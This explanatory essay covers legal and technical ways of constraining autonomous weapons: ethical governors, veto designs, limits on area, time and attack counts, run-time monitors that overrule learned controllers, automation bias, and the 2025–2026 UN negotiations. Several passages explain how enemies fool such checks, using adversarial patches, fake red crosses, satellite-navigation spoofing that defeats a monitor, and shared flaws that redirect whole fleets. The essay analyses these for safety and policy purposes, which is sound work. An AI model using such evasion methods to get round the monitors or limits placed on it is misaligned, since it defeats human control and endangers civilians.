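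4. It checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If none of them does, it suppresses the attack, even though the law would allow it.
5. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If too much harm remains for a target of that importance, it suppresses the attack.
6. If the attack has passed every check, the governor lets the weapon fire. Otherwise it reports the reason to the operator and to the software that plans the mission.

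The governor has run only in simulation. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where attacks were permitted. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

In the harder of the two main scenarios in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009), an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the attack. A table in the software rated targets from 1 to 5 in importance and listed how much civilian harm each rating allowed, from none at 1 to "high" at 5. Arkin and his colleagues described these values as purely hypothetical.

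So the people who filled in the table and rated the convoy, rather than the governor, had judged whether the deaths in the taxi would be excessive, and they had done so before anyone knew there would be a taxi. This may be a reasonable way to use human judgement, but it doesn't reduce proportionality to logical rules.

The cemetery rule also differs from the law, because the governor suppresses any attack on a target close to a cultural landmark. The corresponding article of the Protocol prohibits acts of hostility directed against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage. It also prohibits using them to support the military effort, and it does not protect every soldier who stands near one. The programmed rule is simple because it replaces a legal question with a measurement of distance, but an enemy who learned it could gather his troops in cemeteries.

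The biggest assumption is that targets can be identified accurately, with a measure of the uncertainty. In the simulations, the governor was told that the soldiers were enemies. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and that such identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect robots to surpass people at it eventually, thanks to faster processing, more sensors and data from many viewpoints. But for the man with the rifle, identification is almost the whole problem, because the rules are easy to apply once the governor has correct information about whether he is a fighter or a hunter.

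The laboratory also built a component that adjusts the robot's behaviour in the field, using a number called "guilt". The number rises if the robot or others observe more damage after an attack than the robot expected, or if people criticise the attack. As it passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons, then of the others. The number cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. This kind of adaptation is much safer than that of the self-adjusting air-defence gun in the previous section, because an enemy who manipulates it can only disarm the robot, not redirect it. He might do so by placing civilians near its targets, which is illegal but not rare. Oddly, the same harm adds less guilt on a more important mission.

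It is not clear whether any armed force has adopted the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback.

### Schieman's three obstacles

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts that the law is as explicit as Arkin suggests. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he identifies three obstacles for a machine that has to follow it.

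One difficulty is that rules vary widely. A computer instruction specifies an exact condition and an exact action, while a moral rule such as "do no harm" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws can fall anywhere between these extremes, and they may require, permit or forbid an action. A machine would have to handle all these kinds of rules and work out how they affect one another.

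Another difficulty is that the meanings of words shift. The Protocol tells forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How demanding this rule is depends on how strictly "reasonable" is read. What people consider reasonable also depends on social norms, which differ between communities.

The third obstacle is that nobody can apply one law in isolation. Schieman's best example is vehicles that collect the wounded. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. To decide whether to attack a particular car, a soldier has to consider the convention, its purpose, the local orders and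 how people in that area have been using cars.

These obstacles are real for a machine that must apply the whole law, but a weapon can comply with the law without applying all of it. If the law forbids driving at an unreasonable speed, a car that cannot exceed 20 km/h will seldom break it, even though the car has no definition of "reasonable". Similarly, engineers can write a rule that allows only clearly lawful attacks, even if that rules out some other lawful ones. A defence that fires only at mortar shells heading for its base comes close to this, provided people have checked where its own rounds will land.

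No such rule is available for the man with the rifle. Any condition that a camera can check, such as "carries a rifle" or "walks towards the road", applies to hunters as well as fighters. If engineers add conditions until the rule excludes every hunter, it will probably also exclude nearly every fighter who has not started shooting. The obstacles therefore matter most for weapons that attack people, or that attack objects with civilians close by.

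People also struggle with vague words, as the ICRC's experts found. Schieman accepts this but says that soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires of them. He does not rule out machines gaining the same understanding, and he notes that larger language models have shown signs of new abilities. Engineers can now give such a model the text of the Protocol and ask it to apply it to a described case. This might help with reconciling several rules, but it would not help the drone identify the man.

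### Something resembling the law

Schieman takes seriously the objection that commanders need machines that comply with the law, whether or not they follow it in any deeper sense. Engineers could then leave out the rules and train a model on examples of lawful and unlawful attacks. Attacking civilians is always illegal, but Schieman replies that the model would learn only "something closely resembling that law", and nobody could be sure how close the resemblance was because nobody can read the model.

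Suppose, for example, that a training set has 10,000 decisions approved by lawyers. Every surrendering soldier in it has his hands up, and every soldier the lawyers said could be attacked is standing with a rifle. A model that learned "attack an armed soldier unless his hands are up" would agree with the lawyers every time. But it would also attack an unconscious soldier with a rifle strapped to his chest, whom the Protocol protects because he cannot defend himself. The radar networks that identified vehicles from the ground around them made the same kind of mistake, so this part of Schieman's argument has good experimental support.

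However, written rules also only resemble the law, as the cemetery rule did. An engineer who forgot about unconscious soldiers would write the same faulty rule that the model learned, though a lawyer who read it might notice the omission.

Schieman also argues, drawing on the philosopher Paul Boghossian, that a machine follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and the rule explains its behavior. Whether the drone follows a rule in this sense matters to anyone who has to predict what it will do in new surroundings, but not to the hunter, who cares only that it holds fire.

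### A weapon that can only refuse

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz propose "minimally-just" autonomy, which is much less ambitious than Arkin's governor. People choose the target through the normal military process. The weapon then checks for a short list of things it must not attack: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signals of surrender. If it unexpectedly detects one in the target area, it abandons the attack. It does not calculate proportionality or decide that an attack is required.

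In this design, a learned model recognises the red cross and a fixed, written rule forbids the attack. This partly answers Schieman, because the prohibition is categorical and only the recognition is approximate. Scholz and Galliott acknowledge in *AI in Weapons* that some recognition tasks are harder than others. A large red cross on a white roof is far easier to detect than a wounded soldier who can no longer fight.

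The main attraction of a veto is that it can cancel attacks people have ordered but can't start new ones. If the model fails to detect a red cross, the weapon does what it would have done without the model. A veto can still cause harm, because a missile that turns away in flight has to come down somewhere, and planners may check their targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

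The veto covers little of the laws of war. It protects only one of the four men who might be on the track, the one surrendering, because hunters and watchmen have no protective sign. One accident Galliott and Scholz want to prevent is a guided bomb hitting a bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. A train has no protective sign either, so the weapon would need a longer list than the one they propose.

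### Fake crosses and false surrenders

If fighters know that a red cross makes a weapon hold fire, they may paint one on an ammunition lorry. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, which is roughly right. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law protects you, intending to betray that belief, for example by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Disguising the lorry as a haystack would instead be a lawful ruse. The Protocol's article on perfidy, however, prohibits it only as a way to kill, injure or capture someone. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army legal text, reports that the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban. A fighter who paints a cross on a lorry only to save it may therefore not breach that article, but he does breach the next one, which forbids any improper use of the emblem.

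False surrender is harder to assess. If the man with the rifle raises his hands and then shoots the soldiers who come to take him prisoner, he has committed perfidy. If he keeps his hands up until the drone runs low on fuel and then walks away, he loses his protection by trying to escape, but by then the drone may have gone. A drone also cannot take prisoners, so even a man who sincerely surrenders to one needs somebody to collect him.

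Galliott and Scholz reply that fake crosses may even help the attacker. Planners can check a suspicious site with the Red Cross, surveillance can spot new crosses because they are conspicuous, and the weapon keeps a log for later review. The weapon responds only to signs the planners did not expect, so they can presumably approve an attack on a lorry whose cross they know is fake.

This works reasonably well for buildings, which stay in one place long enough for someone to check them. It helps much less with a moving ambulance or a man with his hands up. The exception for expected signs also creates a risk. If planners wrongly believe that a hospital has closed and that soldiers now use it, they will expect its red cross, so the weapon will ignore the one piece of evidence that could have corrected them.

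An enemy could also fool the recognition software, with a cross that only the software detects or with marks that hide a real one. Galliott and Scholz cite one experiment in which marks resembling wear made a model misread every stop sign, and another in which object detectors recognised the altered signs every time. They found the second result reassuring but asked for more research. It is less reassuring now, because printed patches have since hidden cars from detectors. Galliott and Scholz also want developers to publish the software and images, so that poorer states can use them and researchers can keep testing them, but this would give attackers an exact copy to practise on. The rule itself has to be public, because people who need its protection must know which signs work.

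A false sign usually delays the attacker or wastes a munition, while missing a true sign kills people whom the law protects. Suppose that commanders order 1,000 attacks, ten of them mistakenly aimed at sites with a protective sign. The weapon recognises 90 percent of signs, real or fake, and wrongly detects one at 2 percent of the targets that have none.

| | No veto | Veto, no fake signs | Veto, 100 fake signs |
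|---|---|---|---|
| Protected sites attacked | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Lawful attacks stopped | 0 | 20 | 108 |

The veto stops about two lawful attacks for each protected site it spares when there are no fakes, and 12 when there are 100. That still seems a good trade-off if the site is a hospital and the attackers can check the target and try again the next day. It is a worse one if a lorry with a false red crescent is carrying a bomb towards a crowded checkpoint, where holding fire could kill civilians.

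The table leaves out another harm from widespread faking. After seeing many false crosses, soldiers may assume that the next one is false too, override the weapon, and attack a real ambulance crew.

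## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

The strongest argument for fixed rules in an autonomous weapon is that some of them limit how much harm an enemy can do by redirecting it, without anyone having to foresee which trick he will use. If a drone's software blocks attacks outside a marked square, more than 30 minutes after launch, or after the fourth shot, these limits still hold when the drone labels everything it sees "tank". By contrast, a rule to hold fire when the weapon detects a red cross depends on recognising the cross, so an enemy who fools the camera can defeat it.

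The law gives people another reason to set such operating limits before use. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike, or exactly where and when. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful. That is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

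### What each limit needs in order to work

| Limit | What it prevents | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attacks on objects outside the listed types | Sensors that recognise the type |
| Area | Attacks beyond the boundary | The weapon's calculated position |
| Duration | Attacks after the commander's information has gone out of date | A clock |
| Number of attacks | Endless repetition of one mistake | A counter, or the size of the magazine |
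| Self-deactivation | Attacks by a lost or forgotten weapon | A timer, a battery or a fuse |

The limit on target type protects least against deception, because it relies on the same target recognition that the enemy is trying to fool. Hardware can help enforce this limit, as in the Harpy, which can home only on something that transmits.

The choice of target type also determines how quickly the rule can go out of date. Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and they can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Tanks seldom change status, so a rule about tanks that was right at launch will probably still be right when the weapon strikes.

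A boundary should apply to where the munition hits, since a drone inside the permitted area may detect a vehicle two kilometres outside it. The boundary also has to allow for the explosion, so if fragments can kill at 100 metres, every aiming point should be at least 100 metres inside the edge.

The time limit matters because the area keeps changing after people have checked it. If a bus uses a road every two hours and a drone is active there for ten minutes, starting at a random moment, the chance that the bus passes in that time is about 8 percent, rising to 100 percent if the drone is active for two hours. The ICRC warns that such changes are more likely and larger when the area is bigger, the operation is longer and the surroundings are busier.

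A munition that destroys itself in its first attack can attack only once, and no enemy can change that. A gun with a large magazine has no such limit, and Scharre describes the extreme case, in which a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

States have regulated crude autonomous weapons with limits like these for more than a century. In 1907 they agreed that naval contact mines must become harmless once the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires some mines to be fenced or monitored and limits how long others may work. Of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also limits numbers. It exempts a weapon from its ban if, among other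 conditions, it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one detects and engages a single target object.

The landmine treaties are also evidence against relying on limits alone. In 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off, because they decided that fences and timers were not enough. A mine that works for only 30 days can still kill a farmer who steps on it in that time.

### Four attacks or 400

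A cap on the number of attacks limits how many wrong targets a weapon can hit, but it doesn't make the weapon more accurate. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in 5 percent of its attacks. If it is capped at four attacks, it will hit 0.2 wrong targets on average (4 × 0.05), compared with about 20 if it has no cap and makes 400 attacks. Even with the cap, there is a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one of the four attacks hits a wrong target.

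The cap is more valuable when an enemy interferes, because the error rate measured on the test range then no longer applies. If the enemy redirects every attack, the capped weapon makes four wrong attacks and the weapon without the cap makes 400. The commander can rely on that limit of four without knowing how the enemy redirects the attacks. But the cap limits only the number of attacks, and one attack on a full bus can kill dozens of people.

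The guarantee also covers only one weapon. If an army launches 100 identical weapons, each limited to four attacks, and the enemy finds a flaw that they all share, the weapons can make 400 wrong attacks in total. Scharre warns that this kind of shared failure could cause "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side.

An average error rate can hide the risk of many attacks going wrong at once. For example, two fleets of autonomous weapons might each make 400 attacks a day, of which an average of 20 go wrong. In the first fleet, each attack has an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, so the daily total is nearly always between 10 and 30. In the second, no attacks go wrong on 19 days out of 20, but on the twentieth the enemy triggers a flaw that all the fleet's weapons share, and all 400 go wrong. Testers who looked only at the average would rate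 the two fleets as equally safe.

An army can lower the worst case by launching fewer weapons at once. If it sends ten and checks what they hit before sending more, the flaw can cause at most 40 wrong attacks before anyone has a chance to notice it. Dividing the 100 weapons equally among five different models would reduce the worst case from 400 to 80, provided the trick works on only one model. Patches that fool one image recogniser sometimes fool another, so the models would have to be different enough not to share the flaw.

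### A small program that can overrule a large one

A limit is useful only if the weapon's software stays within it, and nobody can check every possible output of a large learned model. Engineers address this problem with run-time assurance, in which a small program monitors the model during operation and overrides it when necessary. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches control to a simple controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, when necessary.

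The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the violation. If a drone with a turning radius of 250 metres is flying straight at the boundary at 50 m/s, the simple controller must begin the turn at least 250 metres before the edge. If the monitor checks the position once a second, the drone may travel another 50 metres before the next check, so the monitor should switch at 300 metres. Wind would increase this margin.

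Controlling the trigger is easier, because the fallback is to hold fire. To enforce the cap of four, the monitor keeps a counter that starts at zero. Before each attack, it checks that the counter is below four, adds one, and only then releases the weapon. Every attack raises the counter by one, and the monitor blocks all attacks once the counter reaches four, so there can't be a fifth. This proof covers every request from the learned model, including those nobody thought to test. The monitor must add one before releasing the weapon, because otherwise a crash between the two steps would leave an attack uncounted, and the counter must keep its value after a restart.

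Arkin's ethical governor also sat between the control software and the weapon, but it had to determine whether an object was a hospital or an enemy, whereas this monitor only compares numbers. Its proof still depends on assumptions, chiefly that the hardware works, that nothing can bypass the monitor and fire the weapon, and that the position and time are correct. Proving that every attack will land inside the square also doesn't establish who is inside it.

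Aviation offers practical evidence that such overrides can work. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that continually calculates whether an automatic climb would still clear the terrain ahead. When the margin is nearly gone and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes over and pulls the aircraft up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In these cases the override corrected a human pilot, often one who was disoriented or unconscious, and it had an accurate map of the ground. In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA used learned software to fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. A munition has no room for a safety pilot, so its safety depends on its monitor and the measurements the monitor receives.

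### How an enemy attacks the limits

The ICRC lists spoofing and other deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. An area limit is vulnerable to spoofing if it relies on satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, and a nearby transmitter can replace them with stronger imitations. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team from the University of Texas used false signals to make a hovering drone descend during a test in New Mexico.

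Suppose the permitted square is 10 kilometres wide and false signals shift the drone's calculated position 8 kilometres west. When the drone is over a town 5 kilometres east of the square, it will calculate that it is inside the square. The monitor will then permit an attack on the town without breaking its rule.

An inertial unit can provide an independent check because it tracks the drone's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers and needs no outside signal. Its errors build up over time, but if they cannot exceed 1 kilometre during the mission, the monitor can require the inertial position to be at least 1 kilometre inside the boundary. False signals then cannot cause an attack outside the square. This margin shrinks the area open to attack from 100 square kilometres to 64. The inertial unit must be kept separate from satellite navigation. Many navigation systems use satellite readings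 to correct inertial drift, and an enemy who shifts false signals slowly enough may pull both positions off course together.

Satellite signals also carry the time, so the weapon should use its own clock for the time limit. Even a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is wrong by less than two seconds a day. It is easier anyway for the enemy to wait, keeping his tanks under cover and his radars off for 30 minutes until the drone's time limit expires. He can also use up the cap on attacks by putting out four decoys, but both tactics only help him evade attack.

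Moving civilians into the square is much more dangerous because the weapon can kill them without exceeding any limit on area, time or number. An enemy might divert traffic through the square, or hide tanks beside a school inside it. To avoid hitting these people, the attackers need fresh information, for example from a second drone with a different kind of sensor, and a way to act on it. One option is a weapon that can attack only while it receives a coded permission, renewed every minute. If observers see a bus, they stop sending the permission. Jamming the link also stops the attack, so an enemy can save his tanks this way but can't redirect the weapon.

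### What the Geneva draft and the ICRC ask for

States agreed in 2023 that they should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The more detailed December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS recommends that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. It also recommends that they keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects".

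None of these measures sets a numerical limit. A state could follow the wording with a perimeter 500 kilometres across and a duration of one month, as long as it judged that people could still adequately anticipate and control the effects. The deactivation clause is also loose, because it requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A weapon that nobody can recall would therefore comply if it eventually self-destructed. The draft is also only a stage in the talks. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that states extended the talks for two years in November 2026 without deciding whether the result will be binding.

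The ICRC proposes a binding treaty with stricter limits. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would limit the duration, area and scale of use, including the number of attacks. People would have to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible, and where they could not, it would have to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, including armed fighters.

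The ICRC treats the December clause on "military objects" as an earlier version of the restriction to military objectives by nature, although "military objects" is vaguer and might cover a bus that soldiers have borrowed. The restriction had disappeared from the negotiating draft by July 2026, and in August the ICRC asked states to put it back as a separate clause.

How much a limit restricts a weapon also depends on the people who set it. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September that it read a clause in the latest text as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised. If those parameters let a drone fire at anything that fires at it, the enemy may be able to choose when and where the drone attacks.

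### The gaps that tight limits leave

An enemy who learns where the permitted square ends can park his tanks just outside it. If each drone is active for 30 minutes, covering one square around the clock takes 48 launches a day, and any delay between launches gives him time to move. If the drone may attack only military objectives by nature, he can carry ammunition in civilian lorries. The attackers can still hit those lorries with human-controlled weapons, but only if they have enough crews and working radio links.

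A low cap on the number of attacks can itself be dangerous when a weapon is used for defence. If 20 missiles approach a ship and its gun may attack only four, at least 16 get past it. Such a weapon needs limits on area and target type, and short periods of activation, more than a cap on attacks. The C-RAM guns that protect bases from mortar shells are limited in roughly this way.

Armed forces already accept many of these drawbacks by restricting most of their autonomous weapons to narrow tasks. But the ICRC sees growing interest in offensive loitering munitions, swarms, and wider ranges of targets and situations, all of which make the limits harder to maintain.

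That pressure can weaken a cap even if nobody changes it. An army whose weapons may each make four attacks has to launch at least eight weapons to attack a column of 30 vehicles. If an enemy can redirect all eight with the same trick, he can cause 32 wrong attacks instead of four.

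## Human control: what it adds and what states have agreed

A person supervising those eight weapons might notice after a few attacks that they were hitting the wrong vehicles, and stop them well before the 32nd attack. The supervisor would not need to have foreseen the enemy's trick or even understand it. People can also use knowledge that nobody gave the weapon, for instance that farmers drive along this road in convoy on market days.

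### What a person needs to stop an attack

To stop a weapon in time, a person needs information, time, a working link to the weapon and the authority to stop it. An enemy or the pace of the fighting can take away any of these.

| What the person needs | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The display shows only the weapon's own label for an object | In 2003 a Patriot crew saw a missile on the display where there was a Tornado |
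| Time | Attacks follow one another within seconds | An older Phalanx fires 100 rounds in two seconds |
| A working link | Jammers, hills or distance block the signal | FPV pilots in Ukraine lose control just before impact |
| Authority | Orders reserve the decision for somebody else | An operator has to call headquarters before stopping an attack |

A rough calculation shows how much time matters. Suppose the eight weapons together attack once every ten seconds. The supervisor becomes suspicious after the third wrong attack, then takes 60 seconds to check and to send the order to stop. Six more attacks happen in that minute, so nine go wrong instead of 32. In general, the number of wrong attacks is about

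n + r·t

where n is the number of wrong attacks it takes to raise suspicion, r the number of attacks per second, and t the time in seconds that the supervisor needs to check and stop the weapons. At one attack per second, the formula gives 63. The weapons can make only 32, so all of them go wrong before the order arrives. The supervisor would have to react within ten seconds to hold the total to 13. In a fast engagement, a supervisor is therefore no substitute for a cap on the number of attacks.

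The effect of jamming depends on what the weapon does without a signal. If it needs a person's approval for each attack, jamming prevents it from attacking. If it attacks unless a person objects, as Patriot does in automatic mode, it can keep attacking after jamming has cut off the person who could stop it. An army that makes its weapons autonomous because radio links fail therefore cannot rely on those links to supervise them. Requiring approval for each attack is safer for bystanders, but it gives up the advantage Ukraine sought when it bought drones that can keep flying without a radio link.

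People also spot some tricks more easily than others. Anyone looking at the video would notice a car with a printed patch on its roof, even if the detector missed it. But a well-made decoy tank may fool both the person and the software if they have only the same picture. The supervisor adds most when he has a source of information that the weapon lacks, such as a second drone, a list of expected flights or a call from troops nearby.

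### Automation bias

People who have everything they need to stop a weapon may still not stop it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation when other evidence should have raised doubts. The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust their software, are the standard military example.

Human review can have a large effect. On the road with 1,000 vehicles described earlier, the recogniser flagged 39, of which 20 were not targets. A person who examined every flagged image and caught 80 percent of the mistakes would leave four. If the same person approved half the images without really looking, 12 mistakes would remain. In both cases the army's records would show that a human had approved every attack.

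*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, describes an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which they could follow or ignore. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew the most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

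The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their judgements, so the experiment does not measure how often a trained crew would make the same mistake. It does suggest that a short introduction to a system could make operators trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared Patriot with Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published later in 2024. They attributed part of the difference in how crews relied on the two systems to how the Army and the Navy trained and organised those crews. If they are right, an armed force can reduce automation bias without changing the software.

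But training crews to distrust the machine would be a poor remedy. The crew of the Vincennes believed its own mistaken reports over the machine's correct measurements, and 290 people died. A supervisor has to recognise which of the machine's answers are wrong, which is hardest when an enemy has made a wrong one look normal.

### When control is "meaningful"

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted such control over every individual attack. This required, it said, that the people planning an attack have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a person take a deliberate action to start it, and that somebody be accountable for the result. The group argued that merely pressing a button when a computer prompts it does not meet this standard.

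Article 36's demand does not specify what counts as one attack. A commander who releases eight drones that can each strike four times has taken one deliberate action but may cause 32 strikes. A fixed-rule weapon might meet the demand if the commander knows the area well and the mission is short. But the longer the weapon operates, the harder it is to call its last strike part of the attack he approved.

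Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to watch the weapon all the time:

- Tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing. It must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold him responsible for it.

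The owners of the toy air-defence gun want it to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft. At sea its rule usually separates the two, so the gun tracks its owners' reasons fairly well. An adversary can break that connection by circumventing the rule, for example with a slow armed drone. The gun can therefore meet the tracking condition when people approve it and fail it a month later with the same software. An influence mine fails the condition even when no adversary tries to circumvent it, because it responds to a ship's magnetism regardless of the ship's nationality.

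Learned perception can improve tracking by letting a weapon respond to facts that no speed limit captures, such as a red cross on a roof. It can also create a false impression of tracking, as happened with Shaya's radar networks, which relied heavily on the ground around the vehicles.

Responsibility is easier to trace for the gun, because engineers wrote the limit of 250 m/s, an officer approved it, and both could understand the consequences. But the Tornado shootdown had several causes, including broad criteria, missing identification codes and the crew's training. Many people contributed to these causes, and perhaps none of them understood how they fit together.

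When a frozen model mistakes a bus for a tank, responsibility can still be traced to the people who chose the training images, the threshold and the place where the weapon would operate, if they knew the tested error rate and the conditions under which it held. This is true even though nobody chose the particular feature that caused the mistake. If nobody knew the error rate and those conditions, the requirement that responsibility be traceable is not met, and the commander should not have used the weapon there.

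The problem is deeper for a weapon that learns in the field, because nobody approved the version that carried out the attack. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users may no longer be able to predict it well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. Under international law, a state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use, but that does not identify an individual who should answer for the deaths.

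Other writers would have humans make the decision earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt proposes "advance control directives" for weapons that act too fast or for too long for people to follow. She models them on the medical directives in which patients decide in advance how doctors should treat them if they become unable to speak. Commanders would deliberate before a mission and record what they authorise.

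The proposal suits fixed-rule weapons, since a written rule with limits on area and time is already close to such a directive. It also shares their main weakness, which is that it may not cover every case. This matters more for a commander's directive than for a patient's, because an opponent will look for the cases it omits. The commander's directive should therefore expire soon and leave somebody able to cancel it.

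### From December's draft to September's text

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains a definition, a test for prohibited uses and a standard of human control, as well as its clauses on machine learning and operating limits. The definition covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the parameters of its targets. It therefore includes fixed-rule weapons such as the Harpy and, in automatic mode, the Phalanx gun, though the draft allows states to exclude certain types later.

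On the last day of the September 2026 session, the chair stated for the record how the group understood the final definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that finds targets within a class people have named, but not one used against a specific group of targets that people have selected, such as a particular formation. The American directive makes much the same distinction. Taken literally, the reference to capability would also cover a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, because the same equipment can fire without approval.

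The draft bans the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The same gun might meet this requirement far out at sea but not beside an airport. The ban sensibly treats written rules and learned models alike, since either can be predictable in one place and unpredictable in another.

An enemy who redirects weapons makes their effects harder to anticipate, so a commander has to rely more on operating limits to meet the test. A long mission over a town would be difficult to justify even with a weapon that had never made a mistake in trials. The July draft kept this prohibition and, as ICRC (2026) noted, combined it with requirements that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Written rules have an obvious advantage in explainability, as long as there are few enough for people to understand.

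The draft's standard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A human must assess the legal obligations, and the weapon must operate under a responsible chain of command. To address the ways supervision fails, the draft calls for understandable displays, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and measures against automation bias. States would have to ensure that individuals are accountable and that incidents are investigated, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". "Context-appropriate" allows less supervision for a gun shooting at mortar shells than for a drone over a village, but the draft gives no method for deciding how much less.

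Delegations disagreed most over the word "control". At the March 2026 session, the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations found the US wording too weak to protect civilians. Those that opposed "human control" argued that the concept does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan replied that states should judge a safeguard by whether it addresses today's problems, not by how old its wording is.

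The terms differ in practice. A commander can exercise judgement by studying a map and then launching a weapon that nobody can recall, whereas "control" suggests that people can still influence what happens after launch. "Good faith" and "care" describe the commander's state of mind, and a careful commander may still be unable to stop an attack that an enemy has redirected.

By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", judging by automatic transcripts of Türkiye's closing statement and the chair's later summary. The new order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". While the group was still negotiating, Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended applying "human" to both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece also wanted the weapons to remain subject to human judgement and control under a human chain of command, and told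 the group that it preferred the initial wording. "Meaningful" was absent even from the December draft, and the title of a side event on 1 September, listed by UNODA, referred to a "retreat" from the word.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, so even the United States let the wording pass. How much the states agreed on is less clear. Türkiye said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that where the text uses "must", each state is bound only by obligations it already has. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting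 Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Austria still called the agreed elements a solid basis for a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the Review Conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed that the conference start negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Russia's objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings during the week. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the delegates finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

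States agreed that the group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down".

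The agreement creates no new restriction on any weapon, and existing IHL continues to apply.

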